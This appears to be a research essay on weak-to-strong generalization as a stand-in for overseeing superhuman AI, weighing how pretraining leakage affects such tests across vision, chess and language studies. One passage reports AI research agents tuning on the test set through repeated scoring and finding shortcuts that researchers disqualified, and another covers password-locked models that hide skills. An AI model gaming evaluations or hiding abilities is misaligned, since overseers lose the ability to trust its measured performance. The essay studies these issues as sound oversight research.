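Premise 3 treats the supervisor as pointing to an ability the student already has. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives an example in which a student that scores 60% on a task trains on labels from a supervisor that scores 70% and ends up at 75%. It proposes that the student improves this much because the two models have complementary knowledge. The supervisor gets some items right that the student would have missed, so its labels also teach. If this is correct, PGR measures a mixture of eliciting and teaching.

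A faithful test should include some teaching, because human overseers will know things that a superhuman system doesn't, including what they want from it. The experimenter can also limit how much the labels teach, for example by freezing the student's internal workings so that training can only change how the experimenter reads them.

*A Review of Weak to Strong Generalization*, from a newsletter by sevdeawesome, makes the opposite complaint, that weak labels may only activate what the model already knew from pretraining. According to premise 3, that is exactly what they should do if the model had learned a skill. It is a problem only if the labels activate a set of human answers.

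### From the premises to the design

The conclusion follows from the three premises only if a skill is equally easy to elicit however the model learned it. Burns and colleagues' worry about latent abilities suggests otherwise. If they are right, human demonstrations may matter more than answers, and a test that removed only the answers would still be too easy.

A defender of the answers-only design can reply that this claim about models can be tested. An experimenter could train two students to the same skill level, one with human demonstrations and one without, and give both the same weak labels. If their PGRs matched, the demonstrations would not matter for this purpose. Burns and colleagues ran an experiment with a student trained without human demonstrations, but they had no equally skilled student trained with them for comparison.

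### AlexNet supervises DINO

Their task was to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, into its 1,000 categories. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier trained on ImageNet's human labels. The strong students were two vision models trained with DINO, a method that uses no labels. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO.

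DINO uses two copies of a network. It takes several crops from one image and distorts their colors. The first copy processes every crop, while the second processes only the large ones. Training adjusts the first copy until its output for one crop matches the second copy's output for a different crop of the same image. The second copy's weights are a running average of the first copy's past weights. To match these outputs, the network has to respond similarly to a dog's ear and to the whole dog, which it can learn to do without ever receiving the word "dog".

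Burns and colleagues froze two pretrained DINO models: a ResNet-50, an older design with 23 million parameters, and a ViT-B/8, a vision transformer with 85 million. For each model, they trained a *linear probe*, which is a simple classifier that takes the model's internal features as input. They trained the probes on 40,000 images labeled by AlexNet and tested them on 10,000 other images. For the ceilings, they trained separate probes on the correct labels.

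AlexNet classified 56.6% of the test images correctly. The ResNet-50 student reached 60.7%, against a ceiling of 63.7%, and the ViT student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%. The PGRs are therefore:

ResNet-50: (60.7 − 56.6) / (63.7 − 56.6) = 4.1 / 7.1 = 57.7%

ViT-B/8: (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3 = 41.5%

Burns and colleagues give 57.8% for the ResNet-50, presumably because they used unrounded accuracies.

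Neither student had seen any of the categories in pretraining, so neither could have recalled them. Weak-to-strong generalization therefore doesn't depend on stored answers, at least for this task. This is the most direct support for the answers-only design, because it shows that an experimenter can withhold every answer and still leave a skill to elicit.

Caron and colleagues provide good evidence that the students had most of the skill before they saw AlexNet's labels. In one test, they classified each new image by a vote among the labeled images with the most similar features, without training a classifier. A small vision transformer trained with DINO got 78.3% of ImageNet right this way, so images of the same category were already close together in the model's features. The model had formed these groups without AlexNet's labels, though it still had to learn the groups' names from them.

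### What a linear probe can show

The ResNet-50 turns each image into 2,048 numbers. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of those numbers for each category, using a different set of weights each time, and picks the category with the highest sum. Training changes only the probe's weights, so if the probe classifies images well, those 2,048 numbers must already contain the information it needs, in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

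This restriction also helps to explain how a student can outperform its supervisor. The probe can copy AlexNet's mistakes only if some weighting of DINO's features reproduces them. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this idea into a theorem about predicting numbers, and Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended it to classification. Roughly, and with some technical conditions:

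student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor

Each classifier that the student could become is a point in a region. The theorem assumes that the correct classifier is inside the region, while the supervisor may be outside it. Training moves the student to the point in the region closest to the supervisor. If the region is convex, meaning that it has no dents, that point is closer to the correct classifier than the supervisor was. The improvement is larger when the trained student is further from the supervisor.

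Real models only roughly satisfy these conditions. Mulgund and Pabbaraju repeated the AlexNet–DINO experiment with a blend of 100 probes and a different training objective, and their ViT student scored above the original 64.2%. But even probes trained on correct labels made mistakes, so the correct classifier was outside the region, and the students gained less than the formula predicts. Still, the theorem describes how students can surpass their supervisors without relying on memory of human answers.

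By the same reasoning, the result might not carry over to superhuman systems. Finetuning all of a large model's weights gives it far more freedom to fit the weak labels, including their mistakes. In separate tests with artificial errors, Burns and colleagues found that students generalized better when the supervisor's mistakes were hard to imitate. AlexNet and DINO learned in very different ways, so AlexNet's mistakes may be unusually hard to reproduce from DINO's features. A superhuman model trained on human writing may have no such difficulty reproducing human mistakes.

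A probe can also miss much of what a model can do. Burns and colleagues found that probes trained on correct labels averaged 72% on a group of language tasks, while full finetuning on the same kind of labels reached 82%. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) lists 78.2% with a probe and 83.6% with full finetuning for a DINO vision transformer on ImageNet. The ceilings in the AlexNet experiment were measured with probes, so they understate what the vision models could do.

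More importantly for premise 3, a probe reads a model without changing what the model does. DINO models produce features and take no actions, so they have no behavior to align with anyone's intentions. The experiment shows that weak labels can help people find a skill inside a model, but not that they can get a system to *use* the skill when it writes code or gives advice.

### Human choices behind the images

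Like any stand-in that experimenters can grade, this is a task people can do, and people supplied its correct answers. The choice of categories is a more serious limitation. People gave the categories separate names partly because they look different, and a model that learns from visible patterns is likely to separate them too. The intended concept was therefore salient from the start, whereas whether a program is safe may not correspond to anything so prominent in a model's features.

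The images also carry human information. Caron and colleagues pretrained DINO on ImageNet with the labels removed, but ImageNet's creators had searched the web for pictures of each category and had people check the results. Many of the pictures therefore show one main object, and most categories appear in similar numbers. This suits a method that learns by matching crops of the same picture, because two crops of a dog portrait usually both show the dog, while two crops of a busy street might have nothing in common.

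Caron and colleagues also compared versions of their method, DINO, by how well the resulting features could be used to classify ImageNet images. They never trained DINO on ImageNet's labels, but the labels helped them decide which version worked best.

None of this would let a student recall an answer, so Burns and colleagues are right that the experiment avoids leaking labels. But the experiment still leaves in some human judgment about the task. A stricter version would pretrain the student on pictures that nobody had sorted, such as random frames from street cameras.

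### The stronger student's lower score

The experiment offers little support for the idea that weak labels recover a smaller share of a model's ability as the model becomes more capable, even though the ViT has the higher ceiling and the lower PGR.

The ViT student beat its supervisor's accuracy by 7.6 points, compared with 4.1 for the other student. Its PGR is lower because it had a much larger gap to close. Liu and Alahi (2024), in *Co-Supervised Learning*, varied the gap by changing the supervisor instead. They kept a DINO vision transformer as the student and made better and worse supervisors by retraining AlexNet's final layer for different lengths of time. PGR fell steadily as the supervisor got worse. The comparison isn't exact, because the worse supervisors also gave worse labels, but it shows that PGR can fall without any change in the student.

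The ranking of the two students also depends on the choice of ceiling. Burns and colleagues trained their ceiling probes on 40,000 images, or about 40 per category. In Caron and colleagues' standard evaluation, which uses ImageNet's full training set of about 1.3 million labeled images, probes on the same two kinds of model reached 75.3% for ResNet-50 and 80.1% for the ViT. With those figures as ceilings, the ResNet-50 student would have closed 4.1 points of an 18.7-point gap, or 22%, and the ViT student 7.6 points of a 23.5-point gap, or 32%. This reverses their order, so the original order may reflect how well each probe learns from 40 examples per category. These percentages aren't proper PGRs, though, because the ceiling probes had far more labels than the students.

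Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) ran both pairings again in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, which gives some idea of how stable the numbers are. Their results are shown below in percent.

| Study | DINO student | AlexNet | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 57.8 |
| Burns and colleagues | ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 41.5 |
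| Jeon and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 56.3 | about 62 | 64.0 | 74.0 |
| Jeon and colleagues | ViT-B/8 | 54.9 | 66.8 | 74.5 | 61.0 |

The figure of about 62 is calculated from the PGR. The ResNet-50 again has the higher PGR, so the order stayed the same under similar conditions. But the ViT's PGR rose by almost 20 points between the two studies, more than the 16-point difference between Burns and colleagues' two students. Jeon and colleagues had retrained AlexNet's final layer for the ViT runs and searched for good training settings. For the ResNet-50, varying only how they split the images into training and test sets gave a standard deviation of 5.7 points.

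Two students of different designs can't establish a trend. In Burns and colleagues' larger experiments, PGR rose with student size on language tasks but fell on chess puzzles. To find out whether latent skills become harder to elicit as models improve, someone would need to test label-free students of the same design at many sizes.

### Comparing methods without leakage

Jeon and colleagues tested two methods that Burns and colleagues had tried on language models, which also allows a rough check of whether leakage changes the ranking of methods.

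One method is a confidence loss, which reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions even when the weak labels contradict them. On language tasks, it raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The other method is bootstrapping, in which the weak model supervises a medium-sized model that then supervises the strong one. Bootstrapping helped only slightly on language tasks.

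With the label-free ViT, the confidence loss raised PGR from 61.0% to 68.1%, and bootstrapping lowered it to 55.4%. The confidence loss came out ahead with and without leakage, although by a much smaller margin without it. The two settings differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that leakage doesn't change how the methods rank. It also can't show whether leakage favors prompting, because DINO models can't be prompted.

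Supervisors with different specialties helped label-free students too. Liu and Alahi used a newer DINOv2 model as the student and divided ImageNet's categories among eight versions of AlexNet. Their method assigned each image to the specialist whose label best matched the student's current prediction and dropped labels that looked unreliable. This raised PGR by more than 15 points compared with a single supervisor. On DomainNet, which includes sketches, paintings and photographs, six specialists raised PGR by 14 to 17 points, depending on the form of the labels.

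Label-free students did much worse when Jeon and colleagues moved from ImageNet to animal photographs from automatic cameras, tissue samples that might contain tumors, and satellite images. Ordinary weak-to-strong training gave PGRs of 4.2%, 2.5% and −1.3%. The skill was present, at least for the animal photographs, since a probe trained on correct labels reached 94.8%. The student trained on AlexNet's labels reached only 46.8%, barely above AlexNet's own 43.8%.

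AlexNet was also working with unfamiliar material, so it would be wrong to blame these failures on the lack of stored answers. It had trained on images from other cameras, hospitals or periods, which made its labels less reliable. When Jeon and colleagues kept the ImageNet categories but distorted the pictures with blur, noise or frost, the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of distortion. Human overseers of a superhuman system could easily be in AlexNet's position, judging work unlike what they had learned from. A test that withholds only the answers can include that difficulty, but the experimenter has to add it separately.

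## Skills learned by watching people perform

An experimenter can delete every test answer and still leave the student with thousands of examples of people doing the same kind of work. Burns and colleagues suspect that an ability is easier to elicit if the model could observe it in its training text. Their suspicion leads to an objection to withholding only the answers:

1. The student learned its skill from demonstrations, which are records of people performing the task.
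2. The demonstrations made the task familiar, so the student readily performs it when labels point that way.
3. Weak labels work by bringing out something the student readily does.
4. A system with a superhuman skill would have no demonstrations of that skill.
5. So a test that removes the answers but keeps the demonstrations is easier than the real problem.

Defenders of the answers-only design can reply that the student still has to derive every answer, just as a superhuman system would when an overseer asks about a program nobody has reviewed.

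The reply is correct, but it shows only that the student has the skill. The objection is about how easily flawed labels get the student to use it. For example, two pupils can both find 17 × 28, but one learned multiplication at school and the other worked it out alone with pebbles. A teacher gives each a page of multiplication problems with answers, a few of them wrong, and asks them to continue. The schooled pupil has seen many such pages and ignores the mistakes. The other multiplies just as well but may wonder whether the wrong answers are part of the pattern.

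### How a model learned a skill and how salient it is

Premise 2 assumes that learning a skill from people makes it salient, but salience is a property of the finished model and is separate from how the model learned the skill. During training, the model may have imitated people, found structure in unlabeled data, or learned by trial and error from rewards.

A model that imitates people can learn many concepts that labels might elicit instead of the intended one. A language model learns from human text to write true statements, but also flattery, propaganda and common mistakes. All of these are familiar to it, so familiarity alone doesn't determine which one a set of labels will elicit. A self-taught system may have fewer such alternatives. For instance, a chess program that has never seen a human game hasn't learned to imitate typical human blunders, though it may also lack the concept its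 overseer has in mind.

The objection therefore holds only if demonstrations do more than make the intended behavior familiar. They have to make it more salient than the alternatives, including predicting what the supervisor would say.

Researchers have no agreed way to measure salience, and Burns and colleagues list its definition among their open questions. They tried measuring it by how well a linear probe can read the correct answers from the model's internal features. Finetuning the model on weak labels before training the probes on correct ones raised the probes' average accuracy on language tasks from 72% to 78%. By this measure, the flawed labels made the correct concept more salient, so a concept's salience can change after pretraining.

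### Language, chess and preferences

Burns and colleagues used three kinds of task. Pretraining had prepared the students differently for each, so the tasks give a rough test of the objection. The table shows the results of ordinary finetuning on weak labels.

| Task | Relevant material in pretraining | PGR | With larger students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Probably similar questions and answers | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
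| Chess puzzles | Games by players rated 1800 or higher | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the gap is small | Falls |
| ChatGPT preferences | Probably many conversations, but not these ratings | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Stays low |

The objection predicts the language results but not the chess results. A rating of 1800 indicates a strong amateur, so the students had seen a lot of good play. Each puzzle also used the notation of the pretraining games, listing the moves that led to the position, so the student only had to continue a game, as it had done many times in pretraining. If demonstrations were enough to make a skill easy to elicit, the students should have done well on the puzzles.

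The games were imperfect demonstrations because they record the moves people chose, while the answer to a puzzle is the best move. Still, the models had learned something useful from them, since larger pretrained models solved more puzzles when simply prompted for the next move. Some large students did worse than that baseline after training on labels from much weaker supervisors. In these cases, premise 2 seems right and premise 3 wrong, because the skill was readily available and training on the weak labels led the student away from it.

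Differences in training may explain part of the gap between chess and language. The chess students trained on their weak labels for five passes with no early stopping. The language students trained for two passes, and the researchers stopped early when agreement with held-out weak labels stopped improving. Each chess label was a single move, while the language labels gave the supervisor's probability for each answer, which shows when the supervisor was unsure. Training for more passes on labels that omit this uncertainty gives a student more opportunity to learn its supervisor's mistakes.

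Bootstrapping, which passes supervision through models of intermediate size, substantially improved chess results, especially for the largest students, but had no effect on preferences. It did not change the final student's pretraining, so the low chess scores must have depended partly on the gap between supervisor and student. Leakage alone therefore can't explain the pattern across the three tasks.

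The preference task provides the best evidence for the objection. Extra training on the ChatGPT responses, without the ratings, raised the student's PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, even though the researchers gave the ceiling model the same training. When they also used the correct labels to choose the best stopping point, PGR reached 30% to 40%.

One would expect this result if demonstrations make a skill easier to elicit. But the extra training included the responses that raters had ranked worst as well as good ones. The student may have benefited just from training on this kind of text, and a superhuman system could be trained on its own outputs in the same way. Repeating the experiment with responses from weaker models only would help separate these explanations. Burns and colleagues suggested this but left it for later work.

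### Prompting and finetuning

Burns and colleagues compared prompting with finetuning on seven language datasets, but didn't test their conjecture that leakage helps prompting more. With five correctly labeled examples in the prompt, small models did poorly, but the largest were competitive with finetuned models on many tasks. When a weak supervisor had labeled the five examples, the largest models matched or beat ordinary finetuning on weak labels. Finetuning with the confidence loss still usually did better.

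These results are consistent with the conjecture but don't confirm it, because larger models are also better at learning a new task from a few examples. Testing it would require tasks that appeared in pretraining and tasks of similar difficulty that did not, to check whether performance drops more with prompting than with finetuning on the unfamiliar tasks. The chess baseline is suggestive because, on a task with abundant demonstrations, asking the model directly sometimes worked better than finetuning it on a weak supervisor's labels.

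### When another concept is more salient

Even when a model knows a concept well from human text, a method meant to elicit that concept can pick up a different one. Canavan and colleagues showed this with methods that try to get true answers out of a model without labels for the task. Some prompt the model, and others search its activations for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. The experiments on salience used Llama 3.1 8B.

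The researchers began with school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and asked which solution was correct. They then added a distracting feature that had nothing to do with correctness:

- In one version, the prompt reported a professor's opinion about the answer, which agreed with one of the two solutions at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points.
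- In another version, one solution had extra punctuation. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy.
- In a third, one solution was in the past or future tense. Most methods stayed within 2 points.

A larger problem appeared in datasets that already contained the rival concept. LIAR is a collection of political statements labeled for both factual accuracy and political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. Every method's predictions matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels when the prompt asked about leaning, and almost every method's still did when it asked about accuracy. The exceptions combined many probes into one predictor.

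The same thing happened with comments from a news site. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the predictions of all but one method matched the toxicity labels about as well as the labels for sexual explicitness, or better. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the study, that the prompts clearly stated which concept the researchers wanted, so the wording wasn't to blame.

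Llama had learned about facts, politics and toxicity from human writing, so learning about a concept from people was not enough to make it the salient one. Some of the rival concepts, such as deferring to a professor, also came from human writing. Removing human text from a student's training might therefore make elicitation easier by removing such rivals, but harder in other ways.

The study can't show how much demonstrations help, because it had no comparison model that learned without them. Canavan and colleagues hypothesize that the professor's opinion did more damage than the punctuation because it is more salient to the model, but they inferred salience from the methods' behavior and had no separate measure of it. They also tested no finetuning or weak-to-strong methods. A weak supervisor's labels might steer the student away from political leaning, or make things worse if the supervisor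 had the same bias.

### A test designed to resist memorization

Wen and colleagues tried to rule out stored answers while keeping human-written text in the student's training, so their study comes close to the answers-only design. The supervisor was a Qwen chat model with 500 million parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen base model with 4 billion. The student learned to choose the better of two chat responses, or to judge solutions to mathematics problems or computer programs.

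Most existing methods recovered only about 20% of the performance gap, so the student's familiarity with chat, mathematics and code didn't make these tests easy. Anthropic reports that the AI agents' best method recovered 97% of the gap on chat, 94% on mathematics and 47% on code. The human researchers had recovered 23% on chat. The agents' second-best method recovered 75% on mathematics but made the student worse on code.

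If the datasets work as intended, a student can score highly without stored answers, but Wen and colleagues don't describe how they checked for memorization. One of their mathematics tests used problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a public competition whose answers are easy to find. A student that remembered the final answer to a problem could judge most solutions without following the argument.

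The figure of 0.97 is also somewhat inflated. The agents never saw the test labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test set. On the other two tasks, they found shortcuts that needed neither memory nor the weak supervisor. For example, the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and an agent could check whether a program worked by running it. The researchers disqualified such entries, but removing every leaked answer may not prevent shortcuts like these.

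The study provides less evidence about demonstrations because it never removed them. It does show that the successful methods depend heavily on salience. One method, with a PGR of 0.93, searched the student's activations for a direction that separates true from false before using the weak labels. Another, with a PGR of 0.75, kept only the weak labels that fit how the student already grouped the examples. Neither could work if the student represented the intended concept faintly or in a disorganized way. The second-best method relied on the student's predictions before training, which were much worse on code than on mathematics, and the method failed on code.

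The same dependence matters for the method that gained only half a point, within the noise, on Claude Sonnet 4. The model's preferences before training were too slight to correct the weak labels. It had presumably been trained on at least as many human conversations as the small student, which suggests that demonstrations don't reliably make a skill salient. But the researchers measured Sonnet 4's preferences only through a forced choice between A and B, with no room to reason, and a better question might have brought out the intended concept.

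### Playing better than the training games

Instead of removing the answers or the skill, an experimenter who accepts the objection can use a student that learned the skill without watching people, as the vision models in the ImageNet experiment did. Games allow a stricter version because a program can learn from its own wins and losses. Chess is especially useful because some programs learned it entirely from human games and others learned it without any.

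Programs that learn only from human games can outplay the people in those games, which complicates premise 4. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language-model-style networks on chess games from the website Lichess. They supplied each game as a string of text, without a board or the rules. They trained one network only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500.

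Suppose that k players produced the data, and that player i chooses move y in position x with probability fᵢ(y|x). If every player is equally likely to have supplied any given position, a network that fits the data perfectly learns the average of the players:

f(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x)

If the network picks its moves at random with these probabilities, its expected reward R is also an average:

R(f) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ the largest R(fᵢ)

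A network that copies the players' move probabilities can't do better than the best player. But the experimenter can lower the *temperature*, a setting that shifts probability toward the most likely moves. Near zero, the network almost always plays its single most probable move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players. If each of ten players finds the best move in a position 60% of the time and otherwise blunders in a different way, a network that copies their probabilities also finds it 60% of the time, while one that follows the majority finds it every time.

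The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500 when the temperature was near zero. For the 1000 network, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched a strong chess engine's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The average estimated chance of winning rose only from 37.8% to 40.0%, because most of the benefit came from a small number of positions where a blunder would have greatly reduced that chance.

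The network trained on players up to 1500 didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest its data lacked variety, and they found that moves in common positions varied less in the datasets from stronger players. A vote removes mistakes that differ from player to player, but not mistakes most players share. They add that the effect isn't evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

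Some superhuman systems may beat every individual doctor or programmer by avoiding the mistakes each of them makes, while rarely doing anything that none of them would have done. The training data for such a system would contain demonstrations of nearly everything it did well, so a test that kept those demonstrations would resemble the real case quite closely. Premise 4 holds only for abilities that people lack even when they pool their skills.

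### Skills with no human examples

DeepMind gave its program AlphaZero the rules of chess but no human games to learn from. AlphaZero's neural network estimates how promising each move is and who will win. A search procedure uses these estimates to look ahead. Training then adjusts the estimates toward the moves chosen by the search and the actual result of the game. After enough games against itself, AlphaZero played far better than any person.

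Human concepts could still be detected in AlphaZero's network. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes to detect ideas such as whether a player could be checkmated in one move. They used about 100,000 positions for each idea and repeated the test at many stages of AlphaZero's training. The probes did badly on the untrained network, but for many concepts their accuracy rose sharply after about 32,000 of the million training steps. Piece values estimated from the network's judgments settled close to those in ordinary chess teaching.

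These concepts became readable without any demonstrations, so a skill can take a form that people can pick out without them. A few concepts, however, became less readable as AlphaZero grew stronger. The probes got worse at predicting how Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, scores threats, and in the later layers they also got worse at predicting one of Stockfish's measures of material. Most of the patterns that McGrath and colleagues extracted from the later layers without using human concepts remained unexplained.

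This may be an early sign that, as Burns and colleagues worry, human concepts become harder to find as a system moves beyond human ability. Or AlphaZero may simply have developed a better idea of a threat than the one Stockfish's programmers wrote down. In that case, the probes failed because the labels were crude, and a weak supervisor's labels would be crude too.

Salience also affects how many labels an overseer needs. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that matched known concepts, and tested them on new positions. In one late layer, the required conditions held 99% of the time for concepts about which pieces were present, 92% for a set of strategic themes and 76% for parts of Stockfish's evaluation. About ten labeled examples were often enough for the piece concepts, which are easy because AlphaZero's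 input already includes which pieces are on the board. The strategic themes also needed few examples. All of these labels were correct, so the result shows that a self-taught system's concepts can be accessible, but not that weak labels would find them.

The published version of the work, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), went after concepts that people may not have. For a given position, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with worse lines it had considered. They then solved for a direction v in the network's activations:

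minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations for the chosen and rejected lines after t moves. Minimizing ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in v, keeps the direction simple. The resulting feature is one that AlphaZero's preferred plan has more of at every step. Reversing the inequality finds features that the plan has less of.

The researchers kept a candidate concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero didn't already know it and could learn it from examples, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They dropped 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games described those concepts just as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games did.

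They then tested whether four leading grandmasters could learn what was left. Each grandmaster attempted puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterward. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move exposed the opposing king just enough for a later queen sacrifice to work.

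All four players improved, but the study had no comparison group that practiced on unrelated positions, and a puzzle counted as solved only if the player found AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Even so, the study is evidence that people can acquire some knowledge that was not in any human demonstration.

The AlphaZero study doesn't show that weak supervision can elicit such concepts. The researchers found them using AlphaZero's own search, which already distinguishes good plans from bad ones, and the stronger player then taught the weaker one. Human overseers would be the weaker party, and would have to elicit a concept using labels from people who don't yet understand it.

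### A matched comparison in chess

Chess would be a good domain for comparing two equally skilled students, one trained with demonstrations and one without. An experimenter could take one network trained on human games and another trained through self-play, then finetune both on the same labels from a weaker player. A clearly higher PGR for the network trained on human games would support the objection.

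It would be better to ask a question that neither network was trained to answer, such as whether a particular attack on the king will succeed. Asking for the best move would be too easy for AlphaZero, which produces moves without any elicitation. A strong engine could supply the ground-truth labels. The experimenter would also need to check that the two networks had similar strong ceilings on the question, since players of equal overall strength can differ in how well they understand attacks. The test positions should come from both human games and self-play, so that neither network is tested only on familiar kinds of positions.

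A network trained on human games would probably be much weaker than the finished AlphaZero, so a fair comparison would use an early version of AlphaZero that plays well below superhuman level. This comparison would still show whether the way a network learned its skill affects how well weak labels elicit it.

The design is harder to apply to language. The rules of chess determine who has won, so AlphaZero could practice without anyone to imitate. In mathematics and programming, a computer can sometimes check the proof or run the program, but a language model has to understand the problem before it can practice, and it usually gets that understanding from human text. No set of rules determines which of two replies is kinder or more useful. A student that had never read anything people wrote would have no way to practice that judgment, so withholding the demonstrations would also withhold the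 skill.

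## What can be elicited once the skill is removed

If human demonstrations and skill are so hard to separate in language, an experimenter might try removing both. A student without the answers, the demonstrations or the skill would owe nothing to pretraining leakage. But its supervisor might then have nothing to elicit:

1. A weak-to-strong test measures how well flawed labels bring out an ability the student already has.
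2. A student that has lost the skill has no such ability.
3. If it learns to do the task anyway, it must have learned from the labels, which is teaching.
4. So its score doesn't measure elicitation.

No published researcher appears to defend removing the whole skill, so it is best treated as a limiting case. It matters because an experimenter who means to remove less can remove nearly all of the skill without noticing. The design also takes the skill away from the system, whereas on a superhuman task the system has the skill and its overseers lack it.

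The student can still outperform its supervisor if premise 3 is true. Suppose a supervisor multiplies correctly 90% of the time and makes random mistakes. A student that knows no multiplication might find that one simple rule fits most of the labels, adopt it, and get nearly every product right. It would then outperform its supervisor without any elicitation. But this works only if the mistakes have no pattern the student could learn instead, and human mistakes about superhuman work probably would have a pattern.

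### When the gap almost disappears

Removing a skill also makes PGR unreliable, because it lowers the ceiling toward the supervisor's score. Suppose the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling was 90% before the removal. A student that scores 61% has recovered one point of a 30-point gap, or about 3%. If the removal lowers the ceiling to 62%, the same student has recovered half the gap. The table shows how PGR changes as the ceiling falls further, with the supervisor's score fixed at 60%.

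| Strong ceiling | Student | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 61% | 3% |
| 62% | 61% | 50% |
| 60.5% | 61% | 200% |
| 58% | 59% | 50% |

In the last row, the student did worse than its supervisor but still got a PGR of 50%, because the numerator and denominator are both negative. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid when the weak model outperforms the ceiling, and leaves those entries blank.

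Sampling error makes the problem worse. On a test with 1,000 questions, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. An error of that size in the student's score moves PGR by 5 percentage points if the gap is 30 points, but by 75 if the gap is 2 points. Errors in the other two scores add to the uncertainty.

Keeping the old ceiling of 90% would stabilize the number, but it would blame the supervision for what the experimenter had deleted. It is better to report the raw scores alongside a comparison that doesn't depend on the gap. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) uses an "outperforming ratio":

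OPR = error of the strong model trained on a small set of correct labels / error of the student trained on weak labels

Here "error" means avoidable error. If the ratio is below 1, the experimenter would have done better to train the strong model on the few correct labels and ignore the supervisor.

### Why a high ceiling proves little

If the ceiling stays at 90% after the removal, the skill may have survived, or the ceiling model may have relearned it from the correct labels it trains on, often thousands of them. The student may also be relearning the skill, in which case even a stable PGR would measure teaching rather than elicitation.

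The ceiling isn't a strict upper limit either. In *Trust Functions* (2026), students trained on weak labels that had passed a filter sometimes outperformed students trained on ground-truth labels, even though the filter let some wrong labels through. Among chess puzzles, the filter favored easier ones. So the ceiling depends on which examples are used for training as well as on what the model knows.

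A ceiling measured without further training would avoid this confusion. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), researchers trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, so supplying the password showed what a model could do. Without the password, training on four good demonstrations worked almost as well as training on 512. On every task except writing critiques of code, good demonstrations brought the model close to its score with the password.

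The researchers also trained the locked models on demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B. The locked models then did better than Llama 7B but worse than they did with the password. In this weak-to-strong test, the researchers knew the skill was present because they had hidden it themselves. However, an ability that a model has never displayed may be harder to bring out than one that was deliberately hidden.

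### What the student must bring from pretraining

Yao and colleagues analyze a mathematical model that makes the impossibility argument more precise. Each input x is a list of d numbers, and the correct label is f(v\* · x), where v\* is an unknown direction and f is a fixed function. The student has a direction w, and learning the task means turning w toward v\*. The product w · v\* is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are perpendicular.

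A student without pretraining starts in a random direction, so w · v\* is typically about 1/√d. With 10,000 dimensions that is 0.01, which means w is almost perpendicular to v\*. Yao and colleagues represent hard tasks with functions f that have no simple overall trend. For these functions, the examples give almost no indication of which way to turn w when it is nearly perpendicular to v\*. If the number of examples grows only in proportion to d, noise overwhelms the signal and the student gets no closer to v\*, even with correct labels.

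The ceiling model therefore fails too. The weak supervisor outperforms it because, by assumption, the supervisor's direction overlaps with v\* by a fixed amount. In this setting, removing everything the student gained from pretraining makes the PGR meaningless, as in the last row of the table.

Now suppose that pretraining has brought w to within a distance D of v\*. Yao and colleagues prove that inside a certain region

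pull toward v\* ≥ μD² − φD

where μ measures how strongly correct labels would pull the student in, and φ limits how far the supervisor's bias can push it off course. The right-hand side is positive as long as D is greater than φ/μ, so the student keeps improving until it is about that close. The proof guarantees this only within a few degrees of v\* (between 0.6 and 6.1 for the three functions they worked out), but in simulations it worked from as far away as about 50 degrees.

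A student may still learn a missing skill if it gets enough examples. For a closely related model, *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) cites a result that ordinary training from a random start finds the direction with roughly d^(p−1) examples, where d is the number of dimensions and p measures the task's difficulty. For hard tasks, p is at least 3. With 10,000 dimensions and p = 3, that is about 100 million examples. Teaching the skill can therefore take far more data than an elicitation experiment would normally use.

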